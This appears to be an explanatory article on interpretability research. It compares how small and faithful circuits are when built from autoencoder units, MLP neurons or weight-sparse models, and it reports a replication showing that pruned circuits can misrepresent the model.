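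The autoencoder units were also easier to understand. Machine learning researchers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and units in the agreement circuits averaged 62, compared with 30 for neurons in the neuron circuits. In one small circuit, units for the subject's number pass information to units that promote a verb form, with the help of units that detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins. This circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

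Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the 67 units in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, this raised accuracy for profession from 62% to 88% and lowered accuracy for gender from 87% to 54%, close to chance. They tried the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

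### The same benchmark with MLP neurons

Marks and colleagues define a neuron in a footnote as any direction along an axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. For an MLP block, they used the coordinates of its output, which in the terms used for GPT-2 means the values after $W_{out}$. Like BERT's hidden states, this output vector has no privileged basis.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test with true MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at similar faithfulness, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder units.

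To close the remaining gap, the researchers used a different attribution method, RelP. It runs the model normally on a sentence, then treats certain quantities as constants when computing gradients: the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which the activation function scales its input. The model then behaves almost like a linear one for that sentence, so a single gradient per unit is enough:

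$$\text{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial a}$$

Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two numbers, so scoring each number by its value times its gradient counts the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but the scores are 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. RelP corrects this by halving the gradients, so the scores add up to 6. Arora and colleagues used this approximation only to choose the neurons. They tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model by setting the other neurons to their average values.

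With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness (the abstract gives the order of magnitude, 10²). Each neuron counts separately at each position, so a six-token sentence has more than 2.7 million candidates.

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| "Neuron" in an MLP | Coordinate of the block's output | Entry of the middle vector |
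| Attribution | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Autoencoder units per dimension | 64 | 8 |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it |

Most of the reversal comes from the choice of neuron. Arora and colleagues tested both kinds of neuron in the same model with the same attribution method, so the switch from Pythia to Llama cannot explain the 100-fold difference. RelP accounts for the rest of the reversal. It also helped other kinds of unit, though it helped autoencoder units for MLP outputs only slightly.

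The second study's narrower autoencoders might have been at a disadvantage. But in Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with 65,000 units did not yield much smaller circuits than those with 16,000, and MLP neurons were competitive with both. The neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without the partner sentences and used zero as the comparison value instead.

Model design may have helped too. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs can hold more features while keeping activations sparse. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the units transcoders learn are close copies of neurons, which may be another reason. Replacing those neurons with their copies should change a circuit very little.

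### Capitals, sums and opposites

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also traced neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with several steps. One task was to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Given Dallas, the model has to identify Texas and then Austin. The method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model had found the same six groups among units learned by cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers.

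The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. Scaling its activation alone by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is much stronger evidence for a single neuron's role than Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where replacing one neuron never changed the answer as predicted. The neuron helps determine whether the model answers with a capital at all, but it doesn't hold the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

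For addition, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depends on its last digit. For every digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron separated the sums with that last digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. (Values near 0 are as informative as values near 1, because the neuron then contributes less on the sums in question.)

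With so many neurons to search, some might match a pattern by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. They found none for 3, 7 or 9, where the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, and one each for 2 and 5, which divide 10. This control makes the evidence for last-digit neurons convincing. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

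In the third task, the model had to give the opposite of words such as "big" and "hot" in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons distinguished the languages, and tens distinguished the words or the quality they describe, such as temperature. No single neuron represented the relation "opposite of". The evidence is weaker here because the task had only six prompts per language and no comparable control.

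### Small circuits with unclear neurons

The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. Faithfulness depends only on what the neurons contribute to one task, usually on sentences built from a template. A neuron could respond to ten unrelated things in ordinary text, and its circuit could still get a perfect faithfulness score if only one of them occurs in the test.

Some neurons in these circuits look mixed. In the agreement circuit, one neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Plurality might link the two, but the link isn't obvious. The neuron for sums ending in 7 has an automatic description about years in discussions of US presidents. Its role in addition is clear, but the description doesn't suggest it, and "sums ending in 7" would poorly describe what the neuron does in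 text about history.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared at many positions in every task and provided no specific information. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Including connections makes interpretation harder, since starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

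A follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates part of the work. It groups the neurons in a circuit by how they receive and pass on influence, then has a language model describe each group. The descriptions therefore apply to groups of neurons rather than single neurons.

A direct comparison in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) suggests that neurons are harder to sort by concept than learned units. The paper used GPT-5 mini to describe the parts of Gemma 2 2B's circuits for 100 questions about capitals and sort them into concepts relevant to each question.

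| | Parts per circuit | Parts placed in a concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder units | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |

The program left almost four in five neurons unsorted. For some questions, it also found no group of neurons for a concept that appeared among the transcoder units, such as Vermont for a question about Burlington. The gap in percentages is partly due to the sizes of the circuits. Patel and colleagues kept many more neurons than transcoder units so that the number placed in concepts would be similar, and lower-ranked neurons are probably harder to sort. But a reader of the neuron circuit would still have to set aside over 100 neurons to find the 32 useful ones.

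Labels can also make sense without being informative. The researchers ran the same program on transcoder circuits for addition and got 1,885 groups, only 12 of which were named after a step of the arithmetic. Most were named after particular digits or numbers in general. Yet the groups did well on automatic tests of whether their members belong together.

Autoencoders have other weaknesses that neurons avoid. Their errors leave part of the model unexplained, and training them takes extra computation. One broad unit may split into several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder, or a unit may stay off on inputs that a more specific unit already covers. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new kind of learned unit with MLP neurons. Their results support this, but don't show that neurons are generally easier to interpret.

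### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train models whose neurons work better as units of circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

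Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros in the weight matrices with small nonzero numbers.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, keeping as few on as possible while the model still did the task well. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the stream. They fixed the switched-off nodes at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task performance in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

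The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer help produce two signals from the opening quotation mark. One coordinate of the residual stream indicates that there is a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

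A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to this average to detect nested lists. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both caused errors, and the long lists did so even when the researchers tested the complete model rather than the circuit. These failures are good evidence that the circuit describes how the model works, because the researchers had not used them to find it.

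Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, learning maps between the two models' activations. Changing a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the dense model's prediction as expected, though they call these results preliminary.

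Even in these models, not every neuron is monosemantic. Only some parts of the string circuit have the same meaning throughout the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept often occupies several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

### Whether pruned circuits match the model

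A replication in February 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that these circuits can misrepresent the model. It used short stories instead of code and three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. It reports four kinds of evidence:

- **Pruning can solve a nonsense task.** The target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it over 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes.
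- **Important steps can disappear.** In the full model, one attention head looks back at the name. In the pruned circuit it attends equally to every word, and the circuit works only because the remaining nodes respond almost exclusively to names.
- **Nodes can change their meaning.** One node is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.
- **Circuits can generalise differently.** In the task with two names, the pronoun should match the first. The training examples always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also worked. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong.

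The result on the nonsense task is the most worrying one for anyone who treats a small, accurate circuit as proof of a mechanism. A program that can choose which of many nodes to delete can create a new behaviour through those deletions. LayerNorm provides another way to do this, because it enlarges whatever signals the deletions leave, as it does in self-repair, and a few weak signals can then determine the answer. Holding LayerNorm's divisors at their original values led to much larger circuits.

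The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but its author later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Predictions based on the bracket circuit also held in the full model, and the replication's circuits lacked this kind of evidence.

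In the discussion that followed, another researcher reported similar problems with other methods and suspected, but had not checked, that these problems might also affect the recent work on neuron circuits. Suppose four neurons contribute 5, 1, −4 and −1 to the score of the correct answer, a total of 1. A circuit that contains only the second neuron also gives 1, because the other three cancel out. Its faithfulness is therefore perfect, although the first and third neurons have far larger effects. The researcher proposed deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the neurons outside a circuit, so that such cancellations could not make the circuit appear faithful.

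Neuron circuits may be less vulnerable to this problem. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects and kept the top ones, rather than searching for the combination with the best score, so they would have picked the first and third neurons before the second. But their faithfulness figures come from setting all the other neurons to their average values at once. A test with random subsets would show whether the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement remain faithful.
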